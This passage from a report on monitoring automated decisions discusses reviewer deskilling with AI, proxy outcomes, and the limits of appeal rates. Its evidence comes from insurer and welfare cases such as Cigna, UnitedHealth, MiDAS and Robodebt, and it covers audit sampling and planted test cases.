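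The dispute continued in 2012, when Carpenter and three colleagues published another analysis linking time limits to later safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the analysis omitted obvious confounders and used data with several clear errors. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also published a response to the 2008 study. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021), Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li instead studied informal deadlines, such as the end of a month or year, and found more adverse effects among drugs that regulators had approved just before them. This is somewhat harder to explain by risky drugs taking longer to review, because a drug's riskiness has no obvious connection with these dates.

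Together, these studies make it plausible that deadline pressure led to worse reviews, but they don't show conclusively how large the effect was. Counts of safety problems also leave out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

### Reviewers who change after months with AI

A pilot that lasts a few weeks measures how people work with an AI system while it is still new to them. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate several effects:

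- The *immediate effect* is the change when someone uses the AI for the first time.
- The *habituation effect* is the further change as they get used to it.
- The *global effect* is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
- The *skilling effect* is the difference in someone's unaided work after a period with the AI, compared with never having had it.

Suppose an AI system at first prevents 30 misses per 10,000 cases. After six months, radiologists rely on it and look less closely, which causes 40 additional misses. The net effect is 10 more misses than without the system, but a short pilot would have shown 30 fewer. Habituation can also help, if people learn when to distrust the system. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time.

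The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible polyps in late 2021. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. It excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years' experience.

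| Examinations | Doctor found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 226 of 795 (28.4%) |
| After AI arrived, with AI off | 145 of 648 (22.4%) |
| After AI arrived, with AI on | 186 of 734 (25.3%) |

After AI was introduced, the detection rate without it fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) to 22.4%, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. An analyst with data only from after the introduction would have compared that rate with the 25.3% rate with AI and concluded that AI improved detection by 2.9 points. But even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before its introduction, although that difference could be due to chance. An organisation that compares lighter review with full review could make the same mistake if its full reviewers have also become less careful.

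The results provide much weaker evidence about harm to patients. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, per colonoscopy in both periods. They found six cancers before AI was introduced and eight afterwards in colonoscopies without it. The study was too small to detect a modest change in either advanced adenomas or cancers, so it is unclear whether missing the other adenomas harmed patients.

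Critics have suggested several explanations other than lost skill. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been rushed or tired, in which case the study would be evidence about workload pressure rather than lost skill. He also noted that new technology often changes how a clinic works in other ways, and questioned whether doctors with 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months, when they might only have changed their habits.

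Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the increase as a possible confounder and explain that Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. Since the study counted only diagnostic examinations, the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the number of those examinations. But patients from a waiting list may also have been less likely to have adenomas. The later patients were slightly younger too, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and the adjustment only separated patients under 60 from older ones. The fall also varied widely between centres, from about 1 to 12 points, and was largest where detection had been highest. This could happen by chance, because unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

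Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the study, accept that doctors may have changed but question whether this is bad. If an AI system reliably points out polyps, doctors may spend less effort watching for them and more inspecting hidden parts of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation and say it becomes unsafe only if doctors lose the abilities they need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. The argument is reasonable in principle, but the study didn't measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. In their published reply, the researchers who ran the study describe their work as generating a hypothesis, not proving one.

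The Norwegian trial found no such loss. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it, and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5%, and 36.3%. Some of them did few examinations after AI was removed. Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, this group's results before and after AI were almost the same.

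These results don't clearly contradict the Polish ones. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may lose vigilance while they use AI and regain it later. Experienced Norwegian doctors also got no visible benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The measure excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, where more of the loss might have occurred. The estimate is also uncertain enough to be consistent with a fall among experienced doctors from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

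Other evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. In a three-year colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, detection without AI did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this result reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors might have improved over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. This evidence doesn't show that months of AI use generally make reviewers worse, but it is a good reason to measure the catch rate again after six months or a year instead of relying on a pilot's result.

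### When a proxy is good enough

In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed conditions under which an early measure can replace the outcome that matters in a clinical trial. The early measure has to predict the outcome. It also has to capture the treatment's whole effect: once we know someone's early result, knowing which treatment they received should tell us nothing more about their outcome. For lighter review, this main condition, often called the Prentice criterion, is:

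**P(harm | proxy, light review) = P(harm | proxy, full review)**

Here P means probability, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a hospital uses the share of scans that reviewers clear as its proxy. Reviewers clear 97,000 of 100,000 scans under both full and light review, so the proxy shows no difference. But 194 of the cleared patients (0.2%) turn out to have a missed illness under full review, compared with 388 (0.4%) under light review. The proxy fails the criterion because a cleared patient's chance of having a missed illness still depends on the kind of review.

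A single early measure rarely captures every way a decision can cause harm. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang therefore combine several in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). They use older data that include both the early measures and the long-term outcome to work out how the measures predict the outcome. They then predict the outcome for each person in a new comparison and compare the group averages. They tested this on a job training programme in California and found that employment in the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

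An emergency department could use a similar method to estimate how lighter review affects the patients it sends home. In this invented example, the risk estimates come from old records of patients who received full review.

| Patients sent home | Risk of lasting harm in old records | Full review | Light review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came back within 72 hours and needed admission | 10% | 100 | 120 |
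| Came back but went home again | 1% | 400 | 400 |
| Did not come back | 0.1% | 9,500 | 9,480 |
| **Predicted harms per 10,000** | | **23.5** | **25.5** |

The index predicts two extra harms per 10,000 patients, long before anyone could count them. The prediction is right only if the patients in the two groups are comparable, the early measures capture every way lighter review affects harm, and the old risks apply to the new patients.

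### Why lighter review can break the link

The old risks may not apply under light review. In the old records, patients who didn't come back had a low risk of harm partly because a second doctor had checked them before they left. That doctor would have noticed some seriously ill patients who felt well enough to go home. Under light review, those patients go home too, and some don't return within 72 hours. If this raises the risk among patients who don't come back from 0.1% to 0.15%, the number of harms under light review is about 30 per 10,000 patients. Lighter review then causes nearly seven extra harms per 10,000 instead of two, but the early measures are the same in either case.

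The same thing can happen to any proxy that an organisation has tested only under full review. For example, corrections to radiology reports stop when nobody rereads the scans. Another example is the adenoma detection rate, which doctors trust because patients of doctors with higher rates have been less likely to develop bowel cancer. But if AI raises the rate mainly by finding tiny polyps, the increase may prevent fewer cancers than the same increase did when doctors looked more carefully. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026) argues that large trials still have to establish whether better detection with AI leads to fewer cancers and deaths.

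To find out whether a proxy still works, an organisation has to follow some cases from both light and full review until the real outcome is known, and check whether the same early result carries the same risk in both. It has to repeat this comparison after major changes to the AI, the workload or the rule that selects cases for light review. Until then, it can reasonably treat a worsening proxy as a reason to pause and investigate, but it shouldn't treat a stable one as proof that lighter review is safe.

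## What appeals and complaints can show

A successful appeal is often the most visible sign that an insurer or a welfare agency made a wrong decision. But the success rate of appeals covers only the people who appealed, and usually few do. If 90% of the people who appeal against an insurer's denials win, that doesn't show that 90% of all its denials were wrong.

A reversal doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake. The patient may have sent records that the reviewer never had, or the insurer may have given up because the claim was too small to be worth defending. Some failed appeals should have succeeded. Appeals also reveal wrongful denials but rarely wrongful approvals, because hardly anyone appeals a payment they shouldn't have received.

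### What a reversal rate leaves open

Suppose an insurer denies 300,000 claims. Patients appeal 600 of the denials (0.2%) and win 540 of those appeals (90%). Even if every appeal was decided correctly, we don't know how many of the other 299,400 denials were wrong. The insurer could have been wrong in as few as 540 of the 300,000 cases (0.18%) or as many as 299,940 (99.98%).

In general, if *a* is the share of denials that people appeal and *r* is the share of appeals they win, the true error rate lies between these limits:

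**ar and ar + (1 − a)**

The gap between the limits is 1 − *a*, the share of denials that nobody appealed. Studying the appeals more closely can't narrow this gap, but checking a small random sample of unappealed denials can. If experts re-examined 400 of these and found that 60 were wrong, the estimated error rate among unappealed denials would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 19%.

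| Invented example | Denials | Wrong denials |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 600 | 540 (90%) |
| Not appealed | 299,400 | about 44,900 (15%) |
| **All** | **300,000** | **about 45,450 (15%)** |

Appeals corrected only about one in 84 wrong denials. The reversal rate was high because about 1.2% of people with a wrong denial appealed, compared with 0.02% of people whose denials were correct. The insurer could truthfully say that 99.8% of its denials had stood, and a critic that patients won 90% of appeals, but neither figure is close to the true error rate.

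### Cigna's PxDx and UnitedHealth's nH Predict

These invented figures resemble some in lawsuits against two American health insurers, but the real figures come from different sources and don't describe a single company. The 300,000 denials were Cigna's, and the 90% reversal rate is an allegation about UnitedHealth. The 0.2% appeal rate appears in both lawsuits, but it comes from a study of 2021 insurance marketplace plans by KFF, a health policy organisation, and not from either company's records of the disputed denials.

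Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), uses a fixed list of the tests and treatments that the company accepts for each illness, so it doesn't need machine learning. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors denied claims in batches, without opening the patients' files, after a computer picked out the ones that didn't match the list. According to company records, the doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

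At 1.2 seconds per claim, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 claims. Ten minutes on each would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working full-time for two months. Alan Muney, a former executive who helped design the system, said that manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors. In 1.2 seconds, a doctor had almost no chance of catching a mistake, but the list may usually have been right, so the speed alone doesn't show that the denials were wrong.

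For some claims, however, PxDx replaced automatic payment, rather than careful review, with near-automatic refusal. Until 2014, Cigna paid for a nerve test without checking whether each patient needed it. The company estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. The change probably reduced spending on unnecessary tests, but some patients had to pay for tests they needed.

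Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it designed PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings. It emphasised that the review doesn't deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx and that the claims in the lawsuit had not gone through it. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

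A federal judge in California allowed part of the case to proceed in March 2025. The two sides were still collecting evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The patients planned to ask in October for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and the court had scheduled a trial for November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal against a PxDx denial, 25 times the rate quoted in the lawsuit. Appeals were more common in its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the government's Medicare insurance for older people. According to a congressional letter quoted by ProPublica, members appealed about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance and won about 80% of those appeals. By the formula above, between 16% and 96% of the refusals were wrong. These refusals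 came from a different process, so they are weak evidence about PxDx.

UnitedHealth's nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. It compares the patient with similar people in a database of six million. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and families allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions in place of doctors' judgement and told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length.

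The plaintiffs also allege that the tool has a "90% error rate", because over 90% of denials are reversed. They make this claim "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but have not yet proved it. Since they also say that almost nobody appeals, the 90% can only be a share of the denials that people appealed. The lawsuit's accounts of five patients include two successful appeals and several that failed. Those patients aren't a fair sample either, because people who win an appeal quickly have less reason to sue.

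UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool for planning care. According to the company, its care coordinators can approve care but can't deny it, and a doctor reviews each case individually before any denial. Its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 such doctors. How closely the doctors can review each case depends on how many cases the coordinators send them, which these staffing figures don't show.

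The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, leaves open whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. Only the contract claims survive. They concern whether UnitedHealth broke its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make those decisions. The order cites a Senate report that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase could mean more wrong denials, but UnitedHealth may also have paid for unnecessary care before, and naviHealth may have changed more than the software. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members. The case should be ready for trial around December 2027.

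### When a government rechecks its decisions

Michigan re-examined fraud findings whether or not anyone had appealed, so its figures are much more informative about the error rate. MiDAS, the state's unemployment insurance system, used fixed rules to look for discrepancies in claims, and in October 2013 it began deciding fraud cases automatically. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, the state acknowledged that 93% of the findings no human had reviewed were wrong. The state had also confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings from the system's first two years were false.

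The state was still checking about 28,000 other findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. These figures are consistent with the computer alone having decided about 22,000 cases and staff having had some part in the other 28,000. If so, the error rate was about half as high when people were involved, though still far too high for accusations of fraud. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and the agency was reviewing its own findings.

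Compensation payments are even less useful than appeals for estimating how many people an error affected. In January 2024, a judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement over MiDAS, Bridge Michigan reports. The settlement covers only people whose money or property the state seized on or after 9 March 2015. Of the roughly 40,000 people MiDAS accused, only about 8,100 appeared to be eligible, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

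Australia's Robodebt scheme, which also relied on simple data-matching, averaged a person's yearly income over every fortnight of the year, although benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging makes it look as though they earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid this income from the welfare agency while on benefits.

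By 2017, members of Australia's appeals tribunal were ruling against debts calculated this way. The government cancelled or recalculated those debts without challenging the rulings, but kept using the method until late 2019. The tribunal did not publish these first-level rulings, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. In 2021, the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed debts from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. The government had by then agreed to refund the money, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

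An organisation can lose appeals for years without correcting the cause. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth similarly alleges that the company usually doesn't contest appeals that reach a judge, and that no case therefore goes far enough to threaten its general practice. UnitedHealth denies relying on nH Predict for coverage decisions, and no court has ruled on the allegation.

### Early results from Medicare's WISeR model

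In January 2026, the US government began testing prior authorisation (approval before treatment) for certain services in traditional Medicare. The trial, called WISeR, covers six states and runs until the end of 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025). Private companies use AI to help assess the requests. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for their accuracy and speed.

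Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites early figures from the Washington Post. In Texas, about 62% of requests received initial approval, and the rate rose to 84% after physicians reviewed requests not initially approved. This means that out of every 100 requests, about 38 did not receive initial approval, and about 22 of those were approved later.

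If physicians routinely reviewed all 38, this figure avoids the selection problem that affects appeals, because nobody had to complain to get a second review. It also suggests that a rushed physician review could do considerable harm, since up to 22 patients in every 100 depended on it. But some of the 22 may have succeeded only because their doctors sent missing records, and those cases wouldn't be AI errors. The figures also don't show how many of the 16 final refusals were wrong. Georgetown CHIR warns that they cover one state for a short period.

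WISeR's appeals will probably reveal less. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that after a refusal, an appeal is possible only if the doctor provides the treatment anyway and then submits a claim. A patient who gives up the treatment has nothing to appeal. In June 2026, a letter published by Representative DelBene's office (2026) asked CMS for the numbers of approvals, refusals, dismissals and appeals in each state. Dismissals matter because a company could have a low refusal rate while turning away many requests on procedural grounds.

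Later WISeR results may also be hard to compare with earlier ones. Virtix Health, one of the participating companies, says in a *WISeR Model* notice that providers with an average approval rate of at least 80% can skip the process for a year. Providers learned of this in June 2026. The remaining requests will come from providers with lower approval rates, so the overall approval rate could fall even if the companies judge each request as before.

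### Who doesn't appeal

Appealing a small bill is often more trouble than it is worth. Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that the company knew many patients would pay a few hundred dollars rather than appeal. Nick van Terheyden appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test. The test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Van Terheyden is a physician, and most patients would find it harder to argue that a test was necessary.

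A patient who stays in a nursing facility during an appeal could owe thousands of dollars a month if it fails, and may not be able to afford that risk. According to the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, one patient's family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month after losing an appeal. Many of these patients are also old and seriously ill, and may not understand why they lost coverage or how to challenge the decision.

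These differences can mislead an organisation about whom it harms. Suppose it wrongly denies 15% of wealthy patients' claims and 15% of poor patients' claims, but wealthy patients are ten times as likely to appeal a wrong denial. They will have ten times as many successful appeals per 1,000 claims. A manager who used appeals to decide where to improve review would concentrate on wealthy patients, although both groups are wrongly denied at the same rate.

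Appeal rates can be low for reasons other than unreported harm. Many people recognise that a denial was correct, and in other cases the doctor's office corrects a code and resubmits the claim. Only a check of unappealed cases can show how common each explanation is.

### Harm that a reversal doesn't undo

Even a quick reversal can come too late to prevent harm. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth describes Darlene Buckner, who needed rehabilitation after open-heart surgery. When the company refused to approve it, she went home. She won her appeal the next day, but she needed a new referral and did not enter a nursing facility until four days later. She alleges that her condition deteriorated in the meantime, and she was back in hospital by the end of the month. No court has tested this account, and complications can follow heart surgery even with prompt care.

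A wrong decision can also discourage people from seeking care later. According to the lawsuit, Glennette Kell won an appeal over her stay in a nursing facility, but UnitedHealth sent her another denial letter the day before the ruling. She lost her next appeal and paid about $10,000 herself. After another operation, her doctor referred her to a nursing facility again, but she went home because she expected another denial. No appeal record would include her choice to go home, because she didn't ask the company to pay.

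In Michigan, refunds returned the money the state had taken but didn't undo the harm done in the meantime. Democrats in the state legislature said in a statement reported by Michigan Building Trades that false accusations had left families unable to pay rent and led to foreclosures and bankruptcies. They gave no numbers, and some of these families may already have been in financial trouble. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) says that people waited nearly nine years for the settlement. If $20 million were split equally among 8,100 people, each would get about $2,500 before legal fees, which wouldn't make up for losing a home.

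An organisation should record the harm each wrong decision did before it was reversed, in days without care or benefits, money collected, and any treatment the person gave up. Two agencies with the same reversal rate can do very different amounts of harm if one corrects its errors in a week and the other takes a year. Collecting a disputed debt only after the appeal is over would prevent some of this harm, though it would also delay repayment from people who do owe the money.

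Prior authorisation can harm people even when every final decision is right, because they have to wait for the decision. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Cantwell's office, reports longer waits under WISeR at 16 hospitals in Washington State. Cantwell opposes the model and her data come from the state's hospital association, but CMS could check the claim by publishing waiting times.

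### Getting more from appeals

Although appeals can't reveal the error rate, they may show whether it changes with workload. Suppose *e* is the share of denials that are wrong, and *s* is the chance that someone with a wrong denial appeals and wins. Then:

**successful appeals per denial = e × s**

Patients don't know how long the queue was when a reviewer looked at their claim, so the share of wrongful denials that are successfully appealed, *s*, may be the same in quiet and busy weeks. If so, *s* cancels out when we compare them, and the ratio of successful appeals per denial between busy and quiet weeks equals the ratio of their error rates.

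| Invented example | Quiet weeks | Busy weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Appeals | 30 | 54 |
| Successful appeals | 24 | 48 |
| **Share of appeals that succeed** | **80%** | **89%** |
| **Successful appeals per 1,000 denials** | **1.2** | **2.4** |

Successful appeals per 1,000 denials double, which suggests that the error rate doubled too. With so few appeals, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 1.2 to 3.3 times. The share of appeals that succeed rises only from 80% to 89%, so a manager who looked only at that share might dismiss the change as chance. As with fraud losses, the organisation should count appeals by the date of the original decision.

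The comparison fails if *s* changes with workload. A hurried reviewer might write a vaguer letter, which could provoke more appeals or leave people with too little information to appeal. Busy weeks may also bring different kinds of claims, so the organisation should compare similar claims.

An organization can use its review log to compare appeal outcomes after short and long reviews. This comparison is not fully reliable, because reviewers spend less time on cases that look clear-cut. But if denials reviewed in under ten seconds are still overturned on appeal more often than similar ones reviewed for five minutes, the quick reviews are probably missing errors.

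Informal complaints are easier to make than appeals, so they may come from more people. But nobody formally decides whether each one is justified, which makes them better for discovering a problem than for measuring it. After ProPublica's report, Washington State's insurance commissioner said he and other regulators were searching their customer complaints for signs of automatic denials.

Appeals and complaints can show an organisation where to sample other cases at random. This is especially useful with fixed rules, because they repeat the same mistake every time. If several patients win appeals over one test on Cigna's list, the company could recheck a sample of all its denials for that test. Once a tribunal had ruled that averaging could not establish a debt, the Australian government could have searched its records for every other debt calculated that way.

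## Auditing cases that received light review

An organisation can find out how many errors its lighter review misses by rechecking some of the cases. Unlike appeals, an audit doesn't depend on anyone noticing a mistake or complaining. But audits take up scarce reviewer time, so an organisation has to learn as much as it can from a few hundred or a few thousand cases.

### How an audit works

1. After reviewers have finished a batch of cases, a computer draws a random sample of those that got light review, including any that no human opened.
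2. A second person gives each sampled case a full review without seeing the first result.
3. If the two results differ, a third person decides which is right, without knowing which came from the audit.
4. The organisation counts the errors that light review let through and estimates how many there are among all its lightly reviewed cases.

The order of the first step matters, because reviewers who knew which cases would be audited could check those more carefully.

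*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar audit. An AI system checked the materials of a cybersecurity test for AI models twice for inconsistencies. The two rounds agreed on the labels for 1,400 tasks and disagreed on 107, which experts then settled. The researchers drew 90 of the 1,400 tasks, and two people independently reviewed each one without seeing the labels or the AI's reports. The researchers then re-examined every conflict, kept 88 labels and changed two. Checking only the disagreements would have missed these two errors, because both AI rounds had given the same wrong label.

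The organisation should also keep the list of sampled cases and each reviewer's decision. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of faults in the software that runs AI models, does not publish these, so outsiders can check its calculations but can't repeat its audit.

Most audits happen after a decision has taken effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns that the harm may already have happened by then, and that people whose cases aren't sampled remain exposed to the same errors. Delaying the sampled decisions until the audit is finished would protect the people in the sample but make them wait longer.

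### What a clean audit rules out

An audit that finds no misses doesn't show that there are none. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of finding no misses in *n* randomly chosen cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which gives the rule of three:

**upper 95% limit on the miss rate = 3/n**

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. The rule works for samples of more than about 30 cases. The last column below shows it applied to 70,000 lightly reviewed cases.

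| Audits with no misses | Miss rate could still be | Misses in 70,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2,100 |
| 300 | 1% | 700 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 210 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 70 |

Ruling out a rate of one miss in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 clean audits. If the audit finds one miss, the upper limit on the miss rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, and ruling out the same rate takes about 4,700 audits. Light review can fail this test even when it is fairly safe. If the true rate is one miss in 2,000, the chance that 3,000 audits are all clean is only 22%.

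Small samples can also give different impressions of the same process. To check the first filter in *TensorBound*, reviewers examined three samples of 200 excluded records and found none, three and one that the filter should have kept. The first sample alone might have suggested that the filter made no errors, and the second that its error rate was 1.5%. The three samples combined give 4 in 600, or 0.67%. In later rounds, human reviewers reversed 28 of 544 proposed removals, or about 5%, so the first filter's low error rate was a poor guide to the rest of the process. An organisation that uses light review at several stages should audit each stage.

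### Weighting a stratified sample

If most cases arrive at quiet times, a simple random sample contains few from busy periods. The organisation can instead use a stratified sample, dividing the cases into groups and drawing a random sample from each. For example, it could audit 500 cases from busy periods and 500 from quiet times.

| | Peak load | Quiet times | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in light review | 10,000 | 60,000 | 70,000 |
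| Cases audited | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Misses found | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| **Estimated miss rate** | **2.0%** | **0.4%** | **0.63%** |
| **Estimated misses** | **200** | **240** | **440** |

The overall rate has to weight each group by its share of all cases:

**(10,000 × 2.0% + 60,000 × 0.4%) / 70,000 = 0.63%**

Peak-load cases make up half of the audits but only a seventh of all cases, so the unweighted miss rate of 1.2% (12 misses in 1,000 audits) is too high. It would imply 840 misses, nearly twice the correct estimate. The cybersecurity audit shows the same problem in real data. Its unweighted error rate was 2.2% and its weighted rate was 0.85%, because both errors came from a group of 149 tasks that the researchers had deliberately oversampled.

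The estimate of 0.63% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.35% to 1.6%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the quiet times, where each audited case stands for 120 others. One more miss there would raise the estimated total from 440 misses to 560. Auditing about 270 peak cases and 730 quiet ones would give a more precise estimate of the total, but equal samples are better for comparing the two periods.

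The groups can also be based on something other than workload, such as the AI's confidence in its answer. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the estimate is valid even if the confidence scores are inaccurate. The sampling within each group is random and the weights are correct, so poor scores only make the estimate less precise.

An organisation can also have a second AI system check every case and use human audits to correct its results. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how to divide the human reviews among groups of cases in this design. Sampling every group at the same rate wastes human time on groups where the AI already predicts human judgements well. Moving those reviews to groups where it predicts them badly saves the most time when its accuracy differs greatly between groups.

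### When the auditor is wrong

Auditors overlook some misses and sometimes call a correct result wrong. Let *p* be the true miss rate, *a* the share of misses that auditors recognise, and *f* the share of correct cases that they wrongly count as misses. Then:

**apparent miss rate = pa + (1 − p)f**

Suppose the true rate is 0.5%, auditors recognise 80% of misses, and they wrongly object to 0.5% of correct cases. The apparent miss rate is about 0.9%, and more than half of the apparent misses are false. An organisation that knew *a* and *f* could work backwards to the true rate:

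**p = (apparent rate − f) / (a − f)**

When misses are rare, a small error in *f* causes a large relative error in the corrected rate. If the organisation thought that *f* was 0.7% instead of 0.5%, it would estimate a true rate of 0.25%, half the correct figure. Having a third person examine every apparent miss is safer, and at an apparent rate of 0.9% that means examining only nine cases per 1,000 audits.

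Errors that both reviewers overlook are harder to find. The third person can recheck a sample of the cases where the first two agreed. Some errors will also emerge later, for example when a patient is diagnosed with cancer. Experts may not be able to settle every case, as the Norwegian review of interval cancers under several sets of rules showed.

An audit also finds errors that full review would have missed the first time. In the invented example from the first section, the AI was wrong in 1,400 of 70,000 cases, and reviewers caught 50% of errors under light review and 80% under full review. If the two checks miss errors independently, auditing every case would find 560 missed errors (1,400 × 0.5 × 0.8). But light review lets only 420 more errors through than full review would. If the same cases had received full review, the audit would have found 224 missed errors. The organisation therefore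 needs to audit some fully reviewed cases too, without telling auditors which are which.

### Planted cases with known answers

Random audits measure the catch rate poorly when the AI is rarely wrong. If it is wrong in 0.5% of cases, a random audit of 1,000 cases will include only about five wrong outputs, which is too few to distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 80%.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports this problem in a test of an automated scanner that looks for violations in records of AI systems at work. The researchers tried to examine 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records from each benchmark to make violations more common in the sample. They still struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of the scanner's sensitivity remained imprecise.

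An organisation can plant cases in which the AI's output is known to be wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. To study the effect of workload, it can plant similar cases at busy and quiet times. With 100 cases at each, a drop in the catch rate from 80% at quiet times to 60% at busy times would be clear evidence of a difference, but a drop to 70% could still be chance.

*How realistic is threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening?* reports that airports have long tested baggage screeners with planted threats, and that many countries require this. Software projects a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When the screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the projected image.

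Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport planted a threat in 2.9% of bags. It also ran covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners. For each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on planted images, the odds of finding the real item were nearly 1.5 times as high.

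The screeners found 79% of the real items but a larger share of the planted threats. A score of 90% on planted cases therefore doesn't mean that reviewers catch 90% of real errors. Scores on planted cases are more useful for comparing reviewers or periods.

Individual scores also need a lot of data. Buser and colleagues measured their reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences instead of chance. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. If a score has reliability *r*, then *k* times as many images raise it to:

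**kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)**

Raising the reliability of a screener's score from 0.7 to 0.9 takes nearly four times as many images. The researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, before a score affects someone's job. In the last six months of their data, reaching 0.9 would have required 728 images per screener, more than any screener saw. An organisation that only wants to compare busy and quiet hours can pool the results of all its reviewers, so each person needs to see far fewer images.

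Planted cases can mislead in several ways:

- *They may look fake.* In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening*, warn that artificial-looking images could undermine the method. Real AI errors from past cases are probably more convincing than invented ones.
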